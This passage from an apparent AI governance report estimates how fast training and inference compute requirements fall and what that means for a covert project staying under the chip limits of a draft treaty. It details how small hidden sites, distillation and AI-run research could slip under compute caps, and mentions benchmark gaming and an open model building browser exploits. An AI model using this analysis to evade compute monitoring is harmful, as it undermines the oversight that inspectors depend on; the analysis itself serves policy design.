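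The short comparison may give a higher rate because progress has sped up, and the spread of reasoning models since late 2024 makes that plausible. But savings may be largest soon after someone first reaches a capability, while the original run is still easy to improve on. If so, it would be a mistake to extend a rate of 20× or 60× a year over many years. Even 10× a year is hard to believe over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho notes that this rate would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs don't look that different.

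### What could be wrong with the numbers

Missing data affects every estimate. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and researchers usually leave out models whose compute is unknown. If the missing model was the first to reach some score, the estimate starts instead from a later model that used more compute, and the fall looks steeper than it was. Short gaps between releases can distort estimates even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless calculation would compound this fivefold gain over twelve months and put progress at 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year.

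Scher checked whether a few inefficient models were behind the high rates. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which have a reputation for using a lot of compute for their capabilities, lowers the weighted average from 57× to 44× and leaves the median at 16×. Those two models therefore don't explain the high rates, but the large spread between lines is still a reason for caution.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing 9 tests on which leading companies had published results with 10 on which they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized tests. That is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out that models are improving faster on all kinds of tests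 than at the practical work a weapons or AI research project would need them for.

Leaving out post-training compute can bias the estimates in either direction. The figures mostly count pretraining, so they overstate the fall in compute if newer models' scores depend on a lot of uncounted post-training. But studies limited to pretraining also miss real improvements in post-training methods, so they can understate the fall. Ho lists an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. Scher believes that post-training compute was small enough to ignore for the vast majority of the models in the 2023–2025 data.

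The 2024 equation assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so all developers in a given year are treated as equally good. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ, and that they choose how much data to use once they know how good their software is. If better developers also use more data, the equation attributes some of the gains from software to data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less data because their better software lets them compete without it, the estimate is too high.

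The error could be large. Controlled experiments, in which the software stays the same, put β (the exponent on data) at about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that it may be about nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would turn 2.8× a year into about 1.1×. Whitfill stresses that the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, a moderate correlation between data and software quality made true growth of 45 percent a year look like either 16.5 or 93 percent, which is a serious error but much smaller than ninefold.

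Whitfill is right that developers differ. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much out of their compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times as much. But their regression estimates a separate level of efficiency for each major developer, which removes any difference that stays constant over time. They still found shared progress of about 3.5× a year, which makes a true rate close to 1× unlikely, at least for the tests they used. However, a developer that improves faster than the others can still distort the result.

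### Evidence that some scores have stopped getting cheaper

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the pretraining compute and asked how high a score developers could reach with it after post-training. If efficiency is improving quickly, that score should keep rising.

The study used about 5,000 existing results and some 2,400 newly tested models, nearly all with openly available weights. For each of six tests, it fitted a curve so that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute scored below it. It didn't use the single best score because one odd model can distort the result. For example, a version of a tiny Llama model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83 percent on a reasoning test where the next-best version scored 36. A method that tracks the least compute used to reach a given score would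 count such a result as genuine.

Zhang and colleagues divided the existing results into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to results from one period and checked it against models from the next. The curve was meant to have 98% of models below it. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. The curve kept rising on hard mathematics problems and moved somewhat on a test of following instructions.

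If the attainable score at each level of compute stays the same, the compute needed for a given score hasn't fallen. That conflicts sharply with estimates that it falls by 3× or more a year, but the check between periods is weak. The later periods are only three months long, and three months of progress at 3× a year would raise a score of 50 percent to only about 52, going by the relationship between compute and scores that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. Also, a deviation of 2 points from the intended 98 percent can mean that 4 percent of newer models beat the curve instead of 2 percent.

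The newly tested models are a better check, since some came out as late as March 2026. The best of them still scored below the old curves on most tests, with mathematics the main exception. If the training compute for a given capability were falling 3× a year, a score of 50 percent should have risen to about 59 after a full year, and at 10× to about 69, shifts large enough that they should have been visible.

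This finding is compatible with a rate of 3.5× on MMLU-Pro if ordinary developers were catching up with the most efficient ones. The average model would then need less compute each year while the best achievable result stayed the same. A covert project's gain from waiting would therefore depend on how good its researchers already are. A team that already matches the best open developers would gain little on such tests.

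Still, results for open models tested with one leaderboard's procedure may not apply to leading closed models. The early reasoning models made their roughly tenfold gain on GPQA, one of the tests where Zhang and colleagues saw a stable curve. Mathematics also seems closer than factual recall to the skills that would matter for automating AI research. But the mathematics curve rose mainly for models with a lot of compute and showed little sign of improvement for small ones, which helps anyone trying to keep small sites harmless.

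### A range to plan with

A reasonable range for catch-up progress is 3× to 10× a year, with 2× and 20× as outer cases. The 2024 study and Mertens and colleagues support the lower end of the range, while Ho's judgment and the longest reliable line in Scher's data support the upper end. The seven-year comparison with GPT-2 makes 2× plausible as a slow case, and Scher expected 20× for 2026. A rate of 60× depends too much on lines that cover only a few months. The table shows how two years of progress would change the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

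| Yearly fall in compute | H100s needed after two years | Power (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 7,200 | 10 |
| 3× | 3,200 | 4.5 |
| 10× | 290 | 0.4 |
| 20× | 72 | 0.1 |

All of these rates are calculated as if a saving were equally available to runs of every size, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain appears only in large runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual way of inferring algorithmic progress is misspecified for that reason. The range is therefore less reliable for runs that are small to begin with than for large runs that are shrinking.

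Controlled experiments would narrow the range most. Researchers could train models with older and newer methods on equal budgets, at several sizes, and measure the difference directly. Whitfill recommends this because it prevents a developer's choice of budget from distorting the result. Ho wants such experiments at larger scales than academics have been able to afford, along with separate estimates for post-training. Tadepalli also wants better data, because uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined.

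DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher also predicted that a year later, some model would match it with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. The forecast can now be scored, but only with a reliable figure for the training compute of the matching model that used the least, and companies often don't publish one. Inspectors under an exposure agreement could require that figure for every declared run, so they would be better placed than outside researchers to measure how fast their own limits were going out of date.

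## What produces the gains and whether a small project could obtain them

The rate of 3× to 10× a year is an average across models of very different sizes, and most of the evidence comes from companies with plenty of chips. A hidden project with 16 chips, or even 1,000, may not get the same savings. Some more efficient methods help small training runs as much as large ones, but others help only large runs, or work only after someone else has built a large model.

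### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Epoch AI's 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes how researchers at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern model with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

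Most of the components made little difference. The best of the recent refinements reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9, and many reduced it by less than 1.5. The savings also overlapped. Reverting four components together should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 if the individual savings multiplied, but it raised it by only 1.3. Even after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better datasets, the total saving for small models came to about 60-fold.

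Scale-dependent gains, which are small in small runs and grow with the size of the run, seem to explain most of the shortfall. By far the largest comes from the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. It displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. The MIT researchers trained both designs at eight sizes. At around 10^15 FLOP, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower error, which takes larger models to reach, it needed 26 times less. If the curves are extended to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the size the paper uses for a leading run in 2023, even an early Transformer without the later refinements needs 725 times less compute than the LSTM.

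The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. OpenAI's 2020 advice favored model size too heavily, and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. The mistake wasted little compute at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but it wasted a factor of 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP and almost 10 at 2×10^23.

The total saving at 1.3×10^22 FLOP is about 6,930-fold, and these two changes account for 89 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold but leaves their share almost the same. At 10^18 FLOP, the saving over the whole period was only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from a decade of Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the yearly gain at 1.5× for small runs and 2.5× for the largest. The lower rate is close to the 1.7× a year from the comparison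 between GPT-2 and nanochat, both small by current standards.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar split. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, while the team estimates from the literature that methods whose benefit depends on scale can cut it 10- to 50-fold or more. The team tested only one model size, so its division of methods into two kinds rests largely on which ones developers of large and small models chose to adopt.

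### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figures for large runs are extrapolated from very small experiments. The largest Transformer that the MIT researchers trained for these curves had 29 million parameters, which by the usual rule of thumb implies a run of about 2×10^17 FLOP. Reaching 1.3×10^22 FLOP requires extending the curves by nearly five powers of ten, so a slight error in their slopes would change the answer a lot. One sensitivity check in the revised paper puts the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

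The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because developers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. At the compute of 2017, the extrapolated advantage is about 91-fold, while Epoch AI's study gives 60-fold and Josephson's team 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. The Transformer's advantage is clearly large and grows with compute, but the 725-fold figure is probably better read as "hundreds".

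### What counts as a small run

A covert project could do better than the slow rate. A single H100 at 40 percent utilization performs 10^18 FLOP in about 42 minutes. Even 16 of them, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and at that scale a project gets nearly all of the Transformer's estimated advantage. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction are both public, so the project doesn't have to discover them.

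DeepSeek-V3 shows what a fairly small site can do with more recent methods. Its final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. About 1,160 chips could complete that run in 100 days, drawing under 2 megawatts. Josephson attributes the savings to a more efficient way of handling earlier text, less precise arithmetic, and a "mixture of experts" design, in which each word passes through only part of the model. Josephson says the most important of these methods work best at scale. If so, that scale starts at around a thousand chips, and a project of that size could still benefit from them.

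Because some gains depend on scale, part of the rate of algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may reflect growing training budgets, and a project with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, if developers invented nothing new and kept training the same kind of Transformer on ever larger budgets, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still grow by about 63 percent a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, there would be no progress. Comparisons of recent models that reach the same score are less affected, because they follow training runs that are getting smaller.

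Future methods might depend on scale as much as past ones did. Each saving would then make the run smaller, and a smaller run would benefit less from the next method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, by a factor of 1.7 for a run of 10^23, and not at all for a run of 10^20. The table shows how many H100s the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need as the methods improve.

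| Years of progress | Saving of 3× at every size | Saving that shrinks with the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 1,380 |
| 5 | 120 | 270 |
| 10 | Less than 1 | 12 |

For the first few years, the difference is too small to matter to an inspector. It becomes important only when the run is already tiny. The run would fit on 16 chips after about seven years with a constant saving and after nine and a half with a shrinking one. On these assumptions, scale dependence helps an agreement keep very small clusters harmless for longer, but it does little to keep a project from shrinking from a huge site to an ordinary building.

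### Better data

Neither the Transformer nor the Chinchilla correction can explain much of the fall in compute requirements since 2023, because by then almost every language model was a Transformer and the correction was a year old. Data is a likely source of the recent savings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

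Training text from the web is full of duplicates, advertisements and nonsense, and a model learns little from training on them. With well-filtered text, it can learn the same amount in a shorter run. The best evidence that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites is a large 2024 comparison of datasets, whose creators report a tenfold saving in compute for their own filtered dataset. Most of the common web datasets it covered were within a factor of three of each other.

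These savings seem well suited to a small project. The comparison used training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so the gains appear at sizes that 16 H100s could handle in less than three weeks. A project that obtains a copy of a dataset also doesn't have to repeat the work of making it. Theory gives some reason to think that better data could help large runs even more, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it is for the Transformer.

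Filtering can't keep saving compute at the same rate, because duplicates and low-quality data can only be removed once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes filtering as apparently a one-time boost. For reinforcement learning in post-training, by contrast, developers can keep producing new exercises that a computer can mark, such as programming tasks with automatic tests. They are only beginning to learn how to do this well, and AI could perhaps do much of the work.

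A covert project needs few chips to write training exercises, but someone has to make them hard enough to teach a strong model something new, check that the marking is right, and run experiments to find out which ones work. A company with a thousand researchers and a large inference budget can do more of this than a small secret team can. If the company's exercises or the resulting model leak, the team gets the benefit without doing the work.

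### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, the teacher model's worked solutions show the student which steps lead to the answer, whereas ordinary web text might contain a problem with no solution or a wrong one. The student therefore needs less data and less trial and error than the teacher did. Distillation is one of the clearest ways for a follower to match an existing model with a fraction of the compute.

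Distillation works only if a teacher model already exists. A covert project could use a model whose weights are public, buy answers from a company that sells access, steal a model, or train its own teacher. Training its own teacher would require the large training run it was trying to avoid. The other three options depend on how far the declared projects have advanced and how freely they share their models.

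If an agreement stopped every declared project short of a decisive capability, distillation would let a covert project reach the permitted level with little compute. To get from there to a decisive capability, the project would have to rely on other methods, such as reinforcement learning, because there would be no stronger model to distill from.

A small model that performs well may also have needed more training compute than a small project could obtain. Developers often spend extra training compute, through distillation or very long training, to get a model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI estimate that each tenfold saving in inference requires roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute.

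Nobody has established exactly how much of the recent savings came from design, data or distillation. The split matters for an exposure agreement because a small project can permanently keep a design or dataset it copies, but the declared projects set the limit on how much it can learn from a teacher model.

### How much compute it takes to invent a method

A project that can't copy better methods would have to invent them, and that takes compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and estimated the combined speed of the chips used.

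The requirements were often small, as these examples show. The last column converts the speed of the hardware into H100s.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP for experiments | Hardware in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets the model look back at any earlier word | 4×10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplifies how the model rescales its internal numbers | 1.4×10^20 | 0.15 |
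| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces the time chips spend moving data | 6.2×10^20 | 2.5 |

One H100 could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, because they do the same mathematics faster and their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. Some of the nine still need many chips briefly, because they make many chips work together.

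Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been ruled out if each team had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and also about half if each had been limited to 8 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would allow unregistered clusters up to twice that size. Limits on chips alone therefore look unlikely to slow the invention of better methods very much, and Barnett concludes that they would need to be combined with other measures, such as laws.

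The catalogue counts experiments reported in papers, but not the failures before them or the later, larger tests that convinced other developers to adopt a method. It also omits post-training and all work on the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The research therefore took more compute than the catalogue shows. But the teams had no special reason to save compute, and a team with few chips could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

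The computing resources used to develop innovations are also rising quickly. Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Cheaper chips explain only a little of this growth, because the computing power that a dollar buys rises about 1.3-fold a year. If the trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and, where it used substantial FLOP at all, about 10^24 FLOP. A cap well below that level might slow research noticeably. But the trend shows what researchers used as chips became plentiful, which may be more than they needed.

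Scale-dependent methods should be the hardest for a small team to discover, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Josephson thinks this gives developers with a lot of compute an advantage in research. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is "small" for a leading company, but it is large enough to reveal such a method and is out of reach for most other researchers. The Transformer only partly fits this argument, because a method can become far more valuable with scale and still be easy to notice at small scale. Its inventors needed only 4×10^19 FLOP for all their experiments, and its estimated advantage at around 10^19 FLOP is already 20-fold or more.

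A better example is multi-query attention, which makes a model use less memory. The tests at its introduction in 2019 mainly used small models with memory to spare, so the benefit wasn't obvious, but it became important as models grew. A project with 16 chips might well overlook such a technique, while a project with a thousand probably wouldn't.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

A secret project is likely to be short of researchers as well as chips. It could ease the shortage of researchers by using copies of its own model to do research. If those copies found better methods, and those methods made the next copies more productive, efficiency might improve very fast without the site growing.

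Tadepalli models this possibility, holding the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. In the model, AI progress feeds back into research by raising both the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) and the amount of research that a given quantity of inference compute produces on those tasks (efficiency).

Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if both improve fast enough. If efficiency races ahead alone, the project ends up with a vast supply of AI labor waiting for humans to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If capability grows alone, the same limited AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. Under the model's assumptions, the test for efficiency is

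efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

and the returns must exceed 1. Each doubling of research effort then more than doubles efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labor for the next doubling. There is a similar test for capability.

The central estimates pass both tests. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5×) by 0.86 for research effort, which gives 1.07. The returns for capability are much higher, at 3.45. Because the inputs are very uncertain, Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values, and progress sustained its own acceleration in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. It is more certain that the efficiency rate matters. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the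 slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

The test does not depend on the number of chips, so in the model a small project passes or fails it just as a large one does. But a small project starts with less AI labor and would take longer to get going. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. This is a serious omission for a covert site, because the AI researchers and their experiments would compete for the same few chips. Developers already spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

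The case is weaker still because some discoveries save more compute in bigger runs, which a project with a fixed stock of chips can't count on. One of the four estimates behind Tadepalli's efficiency rate tries to count only the gains that don't depend on scale, and it is 0.09 a year, or about 9 percent. If that were the whole rate, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, far too low for the acceleration to happen. Tadepalli gives this estimate a weight of one sixth.

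Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the correction is probably small. The distortion depends on how much compute grew between discovering a method and measuring its value. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow.

In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company tests the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. The older methods would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the reduction at the 2025 scale is a factor of 2.5.

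Whether such a correction can be ignored depends on how fast efficiency was improving to begin with. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, which is logarithmic, by about a quarter. At 10× a year, a rate that Davidson mentions as a rumor about AI companies, progress would still pass Tadepalli's test easily. At Tadepalli's central estimate, a reduction of about 6 percent is enough to fail it. Two of the other estimates behind that central estimate also cover roughly a decade, during which training runs grew enormously, so Davidson's point about short intervals doesn't apply to them. It seems that scale dependence doesn't rule out self-sustaining progress on fixed compute, but that it matters a good deal if efficiency is improving at 2× or 3× a year.

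*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, approaches the same question through the productivity of AI researchers. In its model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from using the company's models in spring 2026. Even that figure, which is probably an overestimate, works out to only 9 percent a point. The paper concludes that AI hadn't reached the threshold but that its contribution was growing. It also cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

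An appendix to the paper suggests that methods may instead have favored large runs because developers expected to have them. A researcher whose budget quadruples every year has little reason to look for a method that works best on 16 chips. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might focus on small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects the same under strict limits on compute. On this reading, small models have progressed slowly partly because researchers neglected them, and a limit on clusters would give researchers a reason to work on them.

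There is little direct evidence yet on whether a small project could obtain these gains. DeepSeek is the obvious example of a developer short of chips, but it responded by reducing the compute needed for a large training run, using methods that work best at scale. It still had well over a thousand chips. No one knows how much a determined project could achieve with a few dozen, and a covert project might be the first with a strong reason to find out.

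## How much compute it takes to use a decisive model

A covert project that trains a decisive model with few chips still has to run it. One copy of a leading model fits on a handful of chips. But designing a new weapon or breaking into an enemy's networks might take thousands of copies working for weeks or months, which could require more chips than training did.

### Why one copy needs so few chips

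Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, while running the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. The rule counts only the parameters used to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP and each token it writes takes about 7.4×10^10 FLOP. Writing 40 tokens a second, much faster than a person can read, would take about 0.3 percent of one H100's peak speed.

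Memory sets the minimum number of chips, because they have to hold all the model's parameters. Barnett puts the files of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a model that size needs at least 13 of them. The H200, a later version with the same speed, has 141 gigabytes, so eight are enough. Either set of chips would stay under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty, which is based on speed and not memory. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to stop developers from linking them for training. Such a cap would also limit which models a small cluster could run.

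Because one copy uses so little of the chips' speed, many users or tasks can share the same set of chips. The chips read the parameters from memory once and use them to write the next token for dozens of tasks at the same time. The number of tasks that can share depends largely on how fast the chips exchange data and how much memory the parameters leave free, since each task needs memory for its text so far.

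### Two fleets from 2026

AI companies now run models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a programming environment. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI says 10,000 agents solved it (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). According to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran an unreleased model and found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Turning the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

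If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of one agent running nonstop. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

Anthropic used a much smaller fleet, of about 950 agents, to search DNA databases, and announced the result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The agents worked for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours, and found an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The system's function was still unknown in October.

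Both results probably make fleets look a little more productive than they are. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, so it had reason to think a solution was within reach. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the other team's work before its release. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that a researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen called the enzyme result essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The researcher also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. A fleet might need far more time to do something that nobody is known to have come close to doing.

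Neither result gave its owner a strategic advantage, and nobody knows how many agents it would take to gain one. Some harmful uses need very few. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The Navier–Stokes proof cost thousands of times more. Developing a weapon, by contrast, involves physical experiments, which extra agents can't speed up much. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel raises capability dramatically. If that is right, adding agents can't make up for a weaker model, and the chips, power and sites a project needs depend mainly on how hard the model is to train.

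### From agents to chips and megawatts

The Navier–Stokes fleet is a convenient example because OpenAI published its total output:

chips = tokens per second for the whole fleet ÷ tokens per second per chip

Writing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours takes an average of 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 for each of the 10,000 agents. Using the total avoids needing to know how many agents were running at once.

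The second number comes from a test described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test replays recorded coding-agent sessions, running more at once until the system becomes too slow. It uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At 30 tokens per second for each agent, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300, which comes in racks of 72 closely linked chips, and 1.4 for the older H200. That is about 1,725 tokens per second for each GB300 and 42 for each H200.

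Matching the Navier–Stokes fleet's output with V4 Pro would therefore take about 240 GB300s or 9,800 H200s. But OpenAI's model surely took more compute to run than V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips made from 2025 through 2027, running nonstop, could supply the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees with V4 Pro, but only 140 to 700 million with today's most capable models. A top model therefore needs roughly 11 to 57 times as many chips per agent as V4 Pro.

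| Model and chip | Chips | Power (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s | 240 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | 9,800 | 14 |
| Top closed model on GB300s | 2,700 to 14,000 | 6 to 29 |

The power column is based on 2.1 kilowatts for each GB300 and 1.4 for each H200, including servers and some cooling. At NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, 10,000 V4 Pro agents would need 0.16 megawatts, but Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the chips and their memory draw, not the power for cooling, networks and ordinary processors.

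The estimate for a top model could easily be several times too high or too low. OpenAI hasn't said how large its unreleased model is. Agents working on a proof might also read more, write longer arguments or wait less often for tools than coding agents do. The assumed speed matters less, because Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, which is almost the same total output as 61,400 agents at 30.

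The price gives a rough check on the number of chips. At $6.5 million for 88 hours, the fleet would have cost about $74,000 an hour, enough to rent around 15,000 GB300s at $5 an hour each (an assumed round number). OpenAI presumably charges more than its chips cost, so a figure within the table's range seems plausible.

By the same method, Anthropic's 950 agents would need 17 GB300s with V4 Pro, or roughly 190 to 940 with a top model. A fleet that size could fit in an ordinary server room or a small data center. The Navier–Stokes fleet would need a site comparable to the one for the 10^26 FLOP training run, which used 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts for 100 days, but would need it for less than four days. A developer that has just trained a model on such a site already has enough chips for a large fleet. After a 27-fold gain in training efficiency, the training site would need only 1,070 H100s.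 Even if each one could run as many agents as an H200, they would support only about 1,500 agents with V4 Pro, or a few dozen to 130 with a top model. If a project needs thousands of agents, its fleet could then determine how many chips it has to hide, rather than its training run.

### Why the type of chip matters so much

A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 or H200 in 16-bit arithmetic, but in this test it runs 41 times as many agents as an H200. Some of that gap may be due to setup, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that a better configuration could improve its result. The GB300 also has about twice the H200's memory, fast links across the whole rack and support for 4-bit numbers, which take up less memory. Eight H200s can barely hold V4 Pro, leaving little memory for the agents' work.

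Larger models widen the difference. On another agent test, NVIDIA reports that GB300s produce up to 15 times as much text per megawatt as H200s with V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. NVIDIA is reporting on its own newest product, but independent analysts see the same pattern. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces a new Epoch AI index that compares chips by memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP per second.

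H100-equivalents are therefore a poor unit for limiting inference. Sixteen H200s and six GB300s both come to about 16 H100-equivalents, but at the rates in NVIDIA's test, the H200s would run 22 V4 Pro agents and the GB300s up to 345. Six GB300s on their own wouldn't reach 345, because that result depends on linking 72 of them, but they would still run far more agents than the H200s. A covert project with old or smuggled chips might be able to train a model but not run many copies of it.

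### How fast inference is getting cheaper

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, so a model with cheap tokens could still be expensive if it needed many more of them. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

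To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the study looked only at open models. Any company can offer these, so they should sell for close to what they cost to run. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about 3× a year. This is close to the lower end of the range for training, but the rate varied widely. On the science test, prices fell 31× a year for the highest scores and 1.7× for the lowest. Programming is the closest to what agents do, but the data on it were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

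A newer estimate is much higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI find that the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five tests. Reaching 75 percent on a hard science exam cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

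A model's price is an imperfect guide to the number of chips needed to run it. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium when it first reaches a level of performance, until competitors catch up. Losing that premium lowers the price without saving any compute. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among closed models with middling scores but not among open ones, which also looks like an effect of competition. Companies backed by investors can sell below cost for a while. And when chips get cheaper, a buyer pays less for the same number of chips, which use as much power as before.

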